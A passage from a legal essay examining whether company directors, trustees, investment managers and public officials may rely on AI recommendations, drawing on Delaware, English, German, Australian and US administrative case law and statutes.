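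Directors face a greater risk of liability when the AI's job is to watch for wrongdoing. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors are liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting legal and safety problems to the board, or set one up and consciously ignore it. Delaware treats this as bad faith, so the charter clause that shields directors from damages for carelessness does not protect them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people. The board had no process for monitoring food safety.

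An AI that scanned safety data and reported to the board would count as a reporting system, and courts do not require such a system to work perfectly. But a director who knew that the AI's reports were the board's main source of warnings, and deliberately never opened them, would be at real risk of liability. Oddly, this director would be at greater risk than one who never opened an AI's valuation of an $800 million acquisition.

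### Two boards and one bad acquisition

Suppose a Delaware company's AI system values a competitor at $1 billion and recommends buying it, so the company buys it for $800 million in cash. Two years later the company writes off $500 million. No director had a conflict of interest, and the company has a section 102(b)(7) clause.

In one version, a hasty board spends 20 minutes on the purchase, and no director has opened the AI's report. The loss fell on the company, so a stockholder who wants to sue has to bring a *derivative* suit, a claim on the company's behalf. She can first ask for documents, but amendments in 2025 mostly limit her to formal records, such as minutes and the papers sent to the board. The minutes would show that the discussion was short, but at this stage she probably couldn't get the log showing that nobody opened the report.

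She then has to ask the board to sue its own members, or explain why asking would be futile. She usually argues that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. But in *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that claims covered by an exculpation clause don't count toward that likelihood. Proving gross negligence, which might have won the case in 1985, would no longer get her past this stage.

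Her remaining argument is bad faith, which would require her to show that the directors knew they had a duty to inform themselves and consciously disregarded it. Twenty minutes of careless deliberation probably wouldn't be enough, but a series of emails in which directors agreed that there was no point in reading anything the AI had approved might be. Without evidence like that, the stockholders bear the $500 million loss through the value of their shares, and the directors pay nothing.

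The finance chief who presented the AI's report is in a worse position, because the clause can't protect officers from the company's own claims. But the board would have to decide to sue, and it might not want a trial about what each person had read.

In the other version, a careful board reads the report and questions the finance chief for two hours. The directors ask which past deals the system used for comparison and what would happen if sales grew half as fast. The finance chief reruns the model, the minutes record the answers, and the board approves the same purchase at the same price. When the company loses the same $500 million, the stockholder has almost nothing to allege. The directors were informed, had no conflict and acted honestly, so a court will not ask whether they should have seen that the AI was wrong.

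The careful board can do the same with its next 30 acquisitions and agree with the AI on all of them. Courts review decisions one at a time, and the duty of care concerns how a board prepares to decide and sets no minimum number of disagreements. Boards seldom vote down proposals from their human managers, and few people would call this abdication. A perfect record of agreement, by itself, would be only weak evidence that the board's questions were for show.

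An AI could also fairly easily produce the paper trail of a careful board. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, suggest that directors could use AI to develop questions for a meeting and to draft the minutes. If the AI also helps management with the answers, the directors may do little more than read its questions aloud. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, proposes that minutes should let a stranger distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. This seems sensible, but an AI could draft minutes that appeared to make that distinction.

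The hasty board's behaviour would matter more if the seller were the company's controlling stockholder. Under section 144, as amended in 2025, approval by a committee of disinterested directors can protect such a purchase from challenge, but only if the committee acted "in good faith and without gross negligence". If the committee had read nothing, that protection might be lost, and the defendants would need another defence, such as proving that the price was fair.

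### Britain and Germany

UK law states the duty more directly than Delaware law does. Under section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, a director "must exercise independent judgment". Directors can take advice, but the final judgment must be their own. The section makes an exception for acts that the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders could perhaps use this exception to approve a policy of following an AI, but the separate duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence would still apply.

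British judges have often dealt with directors who defer to a more confident colleague. In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), a claim against directors of Bernard Madoff's London company, Mr Justice Popplewell said that a director could not let a dominant colleague "bamboozle" him into completely abandoning his responsibilities. But he dismissed the claims and accepted that directors may give weight to the views of a more experienced colleague. Bell thinks that AI can also bamboozle directors because it sounds confident.

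In Germany, section 76(1) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility. German lawyers read this to mean that the board cannot delegate core leadership tasks, including setting basic strategy and supervising senior managers. The board can have others prepare its decisions, so an AI could draft the strategy, but the board members would have to adopt it as their own decision.

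The German rules on expert advice are also more specific. In the *ISION* decision (2011), the Federal Court of Justice considered managers who blamed their lawyers for a share issue that broke the rules on company capital. It held that managers who rely on mistaken legal advice escape liability only if they:

- gave the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the relevant documents;
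- chose an independent adviser with the right expertise; and
- carefully checked whether the answer was plausible.

The court explained in 2015 that managers can do the plausibility check without redoing the legal work. They have to consider whether the adviser had the necessary information, used it, and answered the obvious questions without contradiction.

*ISION* concerned legal advice from humans, so it is unclear how it applies to an AI. Advice from a current AI model could probably pass the plausibility check, since the model can give reasons and answer as many questions as the managers ask. Independence might be harder to show if the company had configured the model itself, or if the supplier had an interest in the deal. The hasty board would fail in any case, because its members did not check anything.

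If carelessness causes a loss, directors outside Delaware are more exposed:

| Place | Can a company excuse directors in advance from paying for carelessness? | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Yes, in its certificate of incorporation | A court can still block a deal before completion |
| United Kingdom | No, though it can buy them insurance | A court can disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years |
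| Germany | No, and it generally cannot waive a claim for three years | Board members have to prove that they took care; if the company insures its managers, they must bear part of a loss themselves |
| Australia | No | The regulator can seek fines and disqualification |

### The Star casino case

The fullest judicial comments so far on directors who use AI come from *ASIC v Bekier*, an Australian case decided in March 2026. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued 11 directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment. ASIC relied on section 180 of the Corporations Act, which requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position.

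Star did business with Suncity, a *junket*, or firm that brings wealthy gamblers to a casino. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. Suncity had its own gaming room at Star, called Salon 95, and media reports linked Suncity to crime. Star also let customers gamble with money drawn on China Union Pay debit cards, which the card company prohibited. Customers obtained more than A$900 million this way between 2013 and 2019, while Star gave its bank misleading explanations of the transactions.

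Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached his duty by failing to deal properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls, mismanaging the risks of Salon 95, and failing to tell the board about problems with the cards. ASIC lost other parts of its case against him, including a complaint about credit for junket customers. It proved every allegation against Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer. Two other executives had already admitted breaches, and the court had fined them A$180,000 and A$60,000 and disqualified them for 18 and nine months respectively. The court listed the penalty hearing for Bekier and Martin for 27 May 2026.

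All seven non-executive directors won, and ASIC did not appeal. They were entitled to rely on management unless they knew, or should have known, of facts that made this unreasonable. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that some of the warnings were in the board papers, but buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. Parts of ASIC's case also conflicted to some extent, because the more the executives had hidden, the less the other directors could have been expected to notice.

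According to Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*, the judge was unimpressed by the non-executive directors' performance and observed that the minutes did not show them asking management difficult questions. But the non-executive directors chose not to give evidence, so ASIC had to prove its specific allegations from the documents, and it could not. A regulator that suspected directors of approving an AI's recommendations without reading them might well have the same difficulty.

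### What Justice Lee said about AI

Justice Lee's comments on AI arose from the size of Star's board papers, which ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. He called them "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs". He did not accept information overload as an excuse, since a board can control what it receives. He suggested that technology could be part of the solution, and thought it would be naive to deny that many directors were already using AI informally to prepare for meetings.

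He objected to directors relying privately on AI summaries without any agreed policy. He wanted boards to discuss the use of AI and adopt formal rules, "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". Under those rules, directors should know when management has used AI to write a paper, and the board should know when its members have used AI to digest one. He wrote that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and that the duty in section 180(1) is personal and requires "informed human judgment".

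These remarks did not decide anyone's liability. Shadow AI Watch (2026) notes that the findings against Bekier and Martin would have been the same without them. The remarks are therefore *obiter*, which means that later courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. This makes *Bekier* weak authority for saying that a director who reads only an AI's summary breaks the law. The court did decide that non-executive directors could rely on managers who had failed them, which is fairly comforting for directors whose managers rely on AI.

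An earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), gives the remarks more weight. The directors of the Centro shopping-centre group had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The finance staff and the outside auditors had missed the mistake. Justice Middleton held that the directors should have caught it themselves, because the law requires directors to approve the accounts and these directors knew enough about the company's debts to see the problem. Relying on an AI summary that repeated the mistake would presumably have been no better an excuse than relying on the auditors. The penalties were mild. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and disqualified the former finance chief for two years, but imposed no penalty on the non-executive directors beyond declaring that they had broken the law.

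So an Australian director's freedom to rely on others depends on the decision. The rules are strict for accounts, which directors must personally understand, and looser for problems that management is supposed to bring to them. An acquisition falls between the two, and the larger it is, the more it looks like a matter the board has to examine for itself.

Bell doubts that any of the Australian statutory protections for directors fits AI well. Section 198D lets directors delegate to "any other person", which excludes software. Section 189 presumes that reliance on advice was reasonable only if the advice came from a human source of the right kind and the director assessed it independently. He considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI's recommendation could use the statutory business judgment rule, because the director must hold a rational belief, supported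 by some arguable reasoning, that the decision is in the company's interests.

Bell's concern is partly that nobody can see how an AI reached its answer. The model's internal workings are hidden, but a modern system will also write out a case for its recommendation. A director who reads that case and is honestly convinced by it has an arguable reason for the decision, and the director's belief could be rational even if the case does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The protection would then exclude a director who read nothing, but it would probably still cover one who reads the case each time and always ends up agreeing.

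### Two men who asked ChatGPT

Australian courts have also dealt with directors who did follow a chatbot's advice. Lanmar, a defence consultancy with about 40 employees, had three directors, each controlling a third of the shares. In 2025 Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor decided that the third director, Drew Landes, was not contributing enough, and they asked ChatGPT how to handle him. The resulting plan, which Cole and Cooper describe in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, treated Landes as an underperforming employee. Its last step was to remove him from daily management and make him a more passive shareholder. Over several months Drebber and O'Connor cut Landes out of the company's hiring, finances and most important bid, and told its bankers not to speak to him.

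In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* (2026), Justice Ashley Black found that this was *oppression*, meaning commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder, because the two men had excluded Landes without making a reasonable offer to buy his stake. He appointed a receiver to sell all of Lanmar's shares. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* quotes him as writing that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

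The men would have lost even if a human adviser had given them the same plan, because the case depended on how they treated Landes. They might have won if they had made a reasonable offer for his shares. *Drebber* confirms that a director who follows bad advice from an AI is responsible for the result, but it doesn't establish that asking an AI is itself a breach of duty.

Delaware's nearest equivalent is *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*. The chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, wanted to avoid a possible $250 million payment to the sellers of a studio it had bought. The company's lawyers warned him about the risks, so he turned to ChatGPT and followed most of its recommendations. The court found that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement by dismissing key employees without valid cause and seizing control of the studio. The chief executive had deleted the chat logs,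 but ChatGPT's output still became evidence at the trial. The case was about a contract rather than directors' duties, but it suggests that directors who consult an AI privately can create a record more useful to a claimant than the minutes.

### Could directors have to consult an AI?

Many directors already use AI, although the most striking figures come from companies that sell software to boards. One of them, OnBoard, surveyed more than 500 board professionals in 2025 and found that 69% had used AI for board work in the previous six months. A survey of American public-company directors by the Diligent Institute and the magazine Corporate Board Member found that half used generative AI to prepare for meetings, but only 22% of boards had a formal AI policy. Diligent also sells board software and now markets an "AI Board Member", so it benefits if directors think their peers are ahead of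 them in using AI.

PwC, which has its own consulting business to promote, surveyed 638 American directors about their boards and got a lower figure, with 35% saying the board had incorporated AI into its oversight role. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian directors' institute (AICD), cites Canadian research in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of regular strategy discussions. These results are compatible, since a director can use a chatbot at home even if the board has not adopted AI. Bell's researchers checked the published board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies in April 2026 and found that none mentioned generative AI.

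As the use of AI spreads, a director who ignores it may start to look careless. Bell discusses several academics who take this view. Patrick O'Malley expects courts to ask whether a board used all the AI tools that could have added value, and Möslein thinks the duty to be informed may grow into a duty to obtain an AI's predictions. An American precedent for this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners had not fitted radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

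Bell thinks that requiring boards to consult everything an AI could find "may well be too prescriptive". A board needs enough reliable information for the decision, which it often has to make under time pressure. Delaware judges have also treated the choice of how much information to gather as a business judgment. I expect a duty to consult AI to appear sooner in Britain or Australia, where directors must meet the standard of a reasonable person, than in Delaware, where a stockholder must show gross negligence and even then usually collects no damages.

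Such a duty could arise from facts like those in the Star case. The non-executive directors escaped liability partly because the warnings were buried in hundreds of pages, where a busy human could plausibly miss them. An AI tool would probably have found them in seconds. Once most boards have such tools, a court may be less willing to accept that a reasonable director would have missed such warnings. A director who asked nothing after the tool flagged them would be in an even worse position.

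A duty to consult an AI would in practice push directors towards obeying it, even though it would not require them to. A board that follows the AI and loses money can point to a careful process and a respected system, while one that overrules the AI and loses the same amount has to explain why it rejected a written warning in its own files. The business judgment rule should protect an honest and informed board in both cases, but directors who are worried about being sued may still prefer not to test that protection in court.

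## May trustees and investment managers hand decisions to software?

Trustees in England and the United States can leave investment to software if they carefully choose and supervise the firm that runs it. But English trustees generally have to decide for themselves who receives the trust's money, and if they sign such a decision without any thought, a court may treat it as if it had never been made. A careless Delaware director is unlikely to face a consequence that harsh. Professional investment managers have the most freedom, because American law does not require anyone at the firm to look at a client's account before the software trades in it.

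### From personal duty to supervised delegation

American trustees once had to do most of their work themselves. The 1959 *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the case law, barred them from delegating anything they could reasonably be expected to do themselves, and specifically the choice of investments. In theory, a schoolteacher who became trustee of her brother's estate had to pick the shares herself. Trustees could delegate clerical tasks, but according to the *Restatement*, there was no clear line between those and tasks involving discretion.

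Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute from 1994, reversed the rule against delegation. The version in the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1995), lets a trustee delegate any investment or management function that a prudent trustee of comparable skills could delegate. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing what the agent does. A trustee who does so is not liable for the agent's decisions.

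The official comment adds that a trustee could not prudently sign a contract that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. This could matter for AI because software licences often heavily limit the supplier's liability. A trustee who accepted such a licence for a system that ran the whole portfolio might be in breach even before the system made any trades.

Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code (2000) applies the same test to a trustee's other powers, as does the Maine Legislature's *Delegation by trustee* (2003). According to the official comment, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprinted, what a trustee may delegate depends on the trust. A family member serving as trustee might prudently delegate some record-keeping that a trust company should do itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee* keeps a duty not to delegate acts of "judgment and discretion",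 but it exempts whatever a prudent trustee could delegate, which leaves little of the old rule against delegation.

Section 807 doesn't reserve any particular function to the trustee. Delegating the choice between beneficiaries would usually be imprudent, because the *settlor* (the person who created the trust) probably picked the trustee for her knowledge of the family. But it might be prudent for a trust with 3,000 beneficiaries and a detailed formula.

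English law is more explicit. Section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000* lets the trustees of a private trust appoint an agent for most purposes, but not to decide:

- whether or how to distribute the trust's assets;
- whether a payment should come out of income or capital; or
- who should be a trustee.

The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000) distinguish between raising income for a charity's purposes and carrying those purposes out. Under the Act, charity trustees can delegate investment, most fundraising and the execution of decisions they have already taken, but not the choice of which projects to fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, similarly warned trustees in a 2024 blog post not to delegate their decisions to AI or base them on AI-generated content alone.

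Trustees who delegate investment need a written agreement and a written policy statement on how the agent should use the power. They can't let the agent limit its own liability, appoint a substitute or act with a conflict of interest unless this is reasonably necessary. The policy statement suits software rather well because it sets out aims and limits in advance, and a program may well follow them more consistently than a fund manager would.

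### Can the delegate be software?

Software cannot be the delegate under these statutes. The English act refers to "any person", and so does New Hampshire's version of section 807, which Counsel Stack's *Delegation by Trustee to an Agent* (2026) reproduces. Other American versions say "agent", but an agent owes the trust a duty of care and submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts, and a program can do neither. English law also lets an individual trustee use a power of attorney to delegate all her powers, including the power to distribute assets, for up to 12 months. The attorney must also be a person, and the trustee is liable for whatever the attorney does.

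These rules allow software to make the investment decisions. If a trustee hires a firm that runs the software, the firm is the delegate, and the statute protects a trustee who chose it carefully and reviews its work. If the trustee subscribes to the same software and lets it trade, there is no delegate, so the trades are the trustee's own and she has to defend them as prudent. Trustees therefore have a good reason to hire a firm rather than use the software directly. Directors are in much the same position, since Delaware law protects them when they rely on an expert firm but not when they rely on a chatbot.

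Under section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, a settlor can give someone other than the trustee the power to direct the trustee's actions. The trustee must obey unless the direction is manifestly contrary to the terms of the trust, or she knows it would be a serious breach of the power-holder's duty to the beneficiaries. According to the official comment, the settlor can also require her to accept directions without question and can exempt the power-holder from fiduciary standards. The power-holder must be a person, but it could be an LLC that follows a program's output.

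Such a trust could let software decide distributions as well as investments. The best argument for upholding it is that the settlor chose it, and trust law is largely about respecting settlors' choices. Some states have replaced section 808 with a newer model law that holds the power-holder to a trustee's duties. In those states, the LLC would have to show that it had met those duties.

### The trustees who never read the deeds

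The English case *Turner v Turner* (1983) very closely resembles the unread approval of an AI's output, except that solicitors produced the documents. A farmer had set up a *discretionary trust*, in which the trustees choose which beneficiaries receive money and how much. He did not understand the trust, and he made family friends the trustees. For years they signed whatever the solicitors sent, including three deeds that appointed trust property to particular beneficiaries. They did not know they had any choice, and thought that reading the documents would be intruding into the farmer's affairs.

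Mr Justice Mervyn Davies held that trustees with a power like this have a duty to consider before they use it. These trustees breached that duty because they had decided nothing and "merely signed when requested". He also reasoned that trustees who never apply their minds to a discretion have not exercised it, so the appointment is void. He therefore set the deeds aside.

The trustees were not dishonest, and the signatures were genuine. On the judge's reasoning, it would not have mattered whether the appointments were sensible, or whether trustees who had read the deeds would have signed them anyway.

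### What *Pitt v Holt* changed

English courts later began to set aside trustees' decisions much more readily, often because the trustees had overlooked a tax. To spare the family the tax, trustees frequently asked for this themselves and admitted that they had done their job badly.

The UK Supreme Court ended most of these claims in two appeals known as *Pitt v Holt*. Derek Pitt had serious head injuries from a road accident, and his wife Patricia managed his affairs under a court appointment. On the advice of a specialist firm, she put his £1.2 million compensation into a trust. The firm's report did not mention inheritance tax, and the trust immediately became liable for about £100,000 of it, which different drafting would have avoided. In the other appeal, solicitors had missed an amendment to the capital gains tax rules.

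Walker (2013), writing for a unanimous court in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, held that judges can intervene over poor deliberation only if it was bad enough to breach fiduciary duty. Mrs Pitt and the other trustees had not breached their duty, because they had followed apparently competent advice, even though it was wrong. The court still set aside Mrs Pitt's trust, on the separate ground of mistake. Even a decision made in breach of duty is only *voidable*, meaning that it stands unless a beneficiary challenges it, and the court can refuse to help, for example because the beneficiary waited too long.

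*Turner* remained good law. Walker agreed with an earlier judge who had distinguished it as a case of equitable *non est factum*, a doctrine for people who sign a document without understanding what it is. He also remarked that some offshore trustees may come close to thinking their job is to obey the settlor without question.

A trustee of an English family trust who has an AI system draft the annual distributions has done her duty if she reads its memo, compares it with what she knows about the family and agrees with it. If the AI's tax analysis turns out to be wrong, she would try to rely on *Pitt v Holt*. One passage of the judgment protects trustees who act on advice from "an apparently trustworthy source", which might well describe a good AI system. Another refers to "apparently competent professional advice", which sounds more like advice from a firm of accountants. The court also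 noted that a professional who gives bad advice may have to pay damages. There may be no equivalent claim over an AI system's answer.

She could also ask the court to undo the distribution for mistake. Macfarlanes' *Setting aside appointments on the grounds of mistake* reports that in *Hopes v Burton* the court was still willing to do this where the tax planning was ordinary. But a claim for mistake generally requires a false belief, and a trustee who never opened the memo may have had no belief about the tax.

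The trustee who signs without reading is a harder case because, unlike the farmer's friends, she knows that she has a choice, so *non est factum* does not really fit. Mr Justice Mervyn Davies's words still describe her, since she never applied her mind to the distribution. A beneficiary could also argue that by always signing what the AI drafts, she has in substance delegated the decision, which section 11 doesn't allow. It is unclear whether a court would treat the distribution as void or only voidable.

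A dispute over a Bahamian family trust suggests that the difference could decide a case. In 2006 and 2009 the trustee, a company called Grampian, moved about 98% of the assets, worth $402 million, into new trusts that excluded a beneficiary named Ashley Dawson-Damer. Its directors had no up-to-date information about her finances and relied on old information from family advisers, some of them hostile to her, who had drawn on newspaper reports. In *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another* (Burrows and Rose, 2025), the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the Bahamas, held that Grampian had breached its duty.

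She still lost, because the court concluded that proper consideration would not have changed the outcome, and that she could not show even that it might have. The settlor had mainly wanted to provide for the next generation, she was already wealthy, and Grampian had kept back 2% of the assets as a safety net for her. She had discovered the transfers only in 2013, and the litigation took ten years and included a 21-day trial.

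On this approach, an unread approval becomes safer as the AI gets better. A beneficiary who proved that nobody had read the memo would also have to address whether reading it would have made any difference. If *Turner* applied, the quality of the AI's answer would be irrelevant. Proving that nobody read the memo is also difficult, because English trustees do not usually have to give reasons for choosing between beneficiaries. The trustees in the tax cases confessed to help the family, but a trustee being sued by a beneficiary has no such motive.

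Trustees do not have to be human, and many are companies. But when a company is the trustee, Walker expects its "responsible officers and staff" to exercise independent judgment. The settlor in the Bahamian case was also a company, and Burrows and Rose took its wishes to be those of a majority of its three directors, all of whom had died before the trial. A trust company run entirely by software would presumably struggle to show that anyone had considered a distribution.

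### Robo-advisers

American law on investment advice has never relied much on the idea that a particular person must consider each decision. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the fiduciary can be a firm. A *robo-adviser* is a firm that typically asks clients about their goals and finances in an online questionnaire, then uses an algorithm to choose and manage their portfolios, often with little human contact.

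In 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator warned that fully automated advisers, as then structured, might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a different view. Its staff issued guidance in February 2017 that recognises robo-advisers as fiduciaries and suggests how they can comply, as the lawyer Stone explains in *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers*. The SEC said there may be a variety of ways to comply.

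According to the Journal of Accountancy's *What to know about robo-advisers*, firms should consider telling clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what it does and what it assumes. They should also consider whether their questionnaire collects enough information to support suitable advice. The compliance measures in the SEC's guidance include testing the algorithm and overseeing any outside company that supplies it (Andrus, 2017, *SEC Issues Guidance for Robo-Advisers, Investors*). The guidance does not require a human to check individual clients' portfolios.

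The SEC confirmed in 2019 that automated advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as others. In 2023 it proposed a rule that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. That left robo-advisers under the general duty, which the SEC can enforce against the firm. In 2022, for example, three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle charges over their robo-adviser. The SEC said they had not told clients that, by Schwab's own analysis, the amount of cash in the portfolios would make clients less money in most market conditions. The complaint would have been much the same if humans had picked the investments, because it was about what Schwab knew and did not disclose.

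One SEC rule even favours software over people. Small advisers normally register with a state, but a firm can register with the SEC instead if it advises clients only through an interactive website where software generates the advice. The rule used to allow an exception for a few clients who received advice in other ways, but the SEC removed it in 2024. A firm that relies on this rule would risk its registration if an employee gave clients investment advice.

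### Workplace pensions

Fiduciaries of American workplace pensions bear personal responsibility but can delegate extensively. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires each plan's documents to provide for one or more *named fiduciaries*. They control the plan and are often a committee of the employer's staff. The plan can let them appoint an *investment manager* to buy and sell its assets. The manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurance company, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary.

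A robo-adviser can meet these conditions if it is a registered firm, but its software can't. The plan's trustee is then generally not liable for the manager's choices, though the named fiduciaries must appoint the manager prudently and keep monitoring it. A comment in the Colorado Revised Statutes quotes the pension scholars John Langbein and Bruce Wolk, who wrote that ERISA "invites the dissolution of unitary trusteeship". They thought this made sense because no single body is best at investing billions of dollars, calculating benefits and keeping records for decades.

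### Why the two kinds of duty differ

The trustees of the family trust with the AI-drafted distributions could therefore lawfully hire a robo-adviser that makes 2,000 trades a year without anyone looking at them, as long as they chose the firm well and reviewed its results. But they would be in breach of duty if they signed a single £20,000 payment to a granddaughter without considering it, and the payment might be void.

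This is better explained by trustees' ability to supervise an investment process by its results than by the amount of money involved. They can compare returns, costs and risk with those of other managers, and replace a firm that does badly. They have no similar measure of whether a disabled son should have received more than his sister. A beneficiary's main protection in that decision is that somebody has to think about it, so a rule that required only a well-supervised process would give her very little protection.

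An AI might consider the family more thoroughly than many trustees do. Grampian's directors did not obtain current information about Ashley Dawson-Damer's finances, and a competent AI system would probably have pointed out the omission. English law would still not count the AI's work as consideration by the trustee. A trustee would meet this requirement by reading the AI's memo and making up her own mind, which might take ten minutes for a £20,000 payment.

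## Must a public official make the decision personally?

A public official usually doesn't have to make the decision personally. Ministers and agency heads leave most decisions to their staff, and courts in the United States and Britain seldom ask how much thought the person who signed gave to the matter. They care more about who else took part. They normally accept a civil servant but may not accept an outside company, and software doesn't fit easily into either group. Australia has dealt with this through statutes that treat a computer's decision as the official's own. Germany's general rule lets software decide alone only where the law gives the official no discretion.

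### Congress, agencies and outsiders

The *nondelegation doctrine* limits how far the US Congress can hand its lawmaking power to others. *Subdelegation* happens when an agency passes on a power that Congress gave it. An agency that lets an AI decide mainly has to worry about subdelegation.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute that delegates power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses it. The Supreme Court has accepted instructions as vague as acting in the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle. The doctrine applies to the statute, not to the agency's working methods. If Congress validly gave an agency head the power to cancel research grants, the statute does not become invalid because a model picked the 600 grants to cancel.

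The doctrine might matter if an agency let an AI system write regulations. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that even this would be constitutional, partly because machine learning works only if someone states its goal with mathematical precision, which most statutes lack. This was a fair point about a model trained to predict which factories were breaking pollution rules, but it applies poorly to current language models. An agency can tell one in plain English to cancel grants that no longer serve the public interest, an instruction no more precise than the agency's statute.

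The leading case on subdelegation is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide when established telephone companies had to share parts of their networks with competitors. The FCC left much of that decision to state regulators. The court held that courts should presume an agency may delegate to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but may not delegate to outsiders unless Congress authorised it. When outsiders decide, it is harder to know whom to blame, and they may not share the agency's aims.

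Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice. But the court added that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions under the guise of taking advice, even if it vaguely claims to have the final say.

This comes close to describing the agency head who signed 600 cancellations in an afternoon. But the rule concerns outsiders, which makes it harder for the university that lost its grant to rely on it. If the agency's own staff built and ran the model, the government would say that the agency head relied on subordinates, as agency heads always have. The university could reply that courts trust subordinates because someone can question, discipline or dismiss them. I think the government would probably win if its staff had tested the model and could explain how they used it. Its position would be weaker if a contractor ran the model and nobody at the agency knew how it selected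 the grants.

### When a private company supplies the answer

The *private nondelegation doctrine* restricts the transfer of government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission approved them.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most useful modern case for questions about AI. The FCC runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private non-profit company forecasts how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the forecast to calculate what telecoms companies must pay. Under the FCC's rules, the figures count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The challengers complained that the FCC simply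 rubber-stamped the company's figures.

The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It held that the company only advised the FCC, which kept the power to decide and had other control over the company, including over its budget and board. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine should exist at all.

Under the 14-day rule, a recommendation takes effect unless a human objects. The decision therefore suggests that an agency could adopt an AI supplier's figures by default, as long as it set the supplier's instructions and could reject the results. But the company's job was mostly arithmetic under detailed FCC rules, which also barred it from making policy. A court might be less willing to accept this arrangement if a supplier's model decided which research deserved public money.

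Coglianese and Lai wrote before this ruling and rely on a different argument. They think courts disfavour private delegation because private parties may serve themselves, whereas an algorithm optimises for whatever objective its operators give it. A program has no motives, but its supplier has interests, and a supplier that updates its model remotely could change which applicants succeed without the agency noticing. Coglianese and Lai accept that the government must actively supervise the operators, and *Consumers' Research* makes that supervision the centre of the legal test.

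### Appointing the judge

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal *officers*, who hold continuing posts with significant authority. The most senior officers also need the Senate's approval. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The Supreme Court held that such judges are officers. Because SEC staff had appointed the judge in his case, Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly appointed judge.

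*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who could cancel a patent without any superior being able to review their decision. The Supreme Court held that only a Senate-confirmed officer could have that much power. As a remedy, it let the director of the patent office review the judges' decisions. The director did not have to review any particular decision, because having the power to do so was enough.

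Suppose an agency replaced its in-house judges with an AI. The AI would hold no office, so the government could call it a tool and say that the agency head had made the decisions. A losing party would reply that a machine was exercising an officer's authority without an appointment. *Arthrex* suggests that the agency would at least have to let a Senate-confirmed official overturn the AI's rulings. If that official also signed the rulings, the constitutional objection would be much weaker. *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996) involved a similar attempt to cure a defect by having properly appointed officials approve an earlier decision, and the federal appeals court refused to examine whether they had really reconsidered it.

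An ordinary statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, may be a bigger obstacle. It generally requires the agency itself, one of its members or an administrative law judge to preside over formal hearings. An AI is none of these, but it could still draft the judge's ruling.

### "The one who decides must hear"

The American rule that most resembles a requirement of personal judgment comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, had fixed the prices that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The statute required a full hearing, but the agents said that Wallace had not heard or read the evidence or their arguments, and had learned about the case only by talking to his staff.

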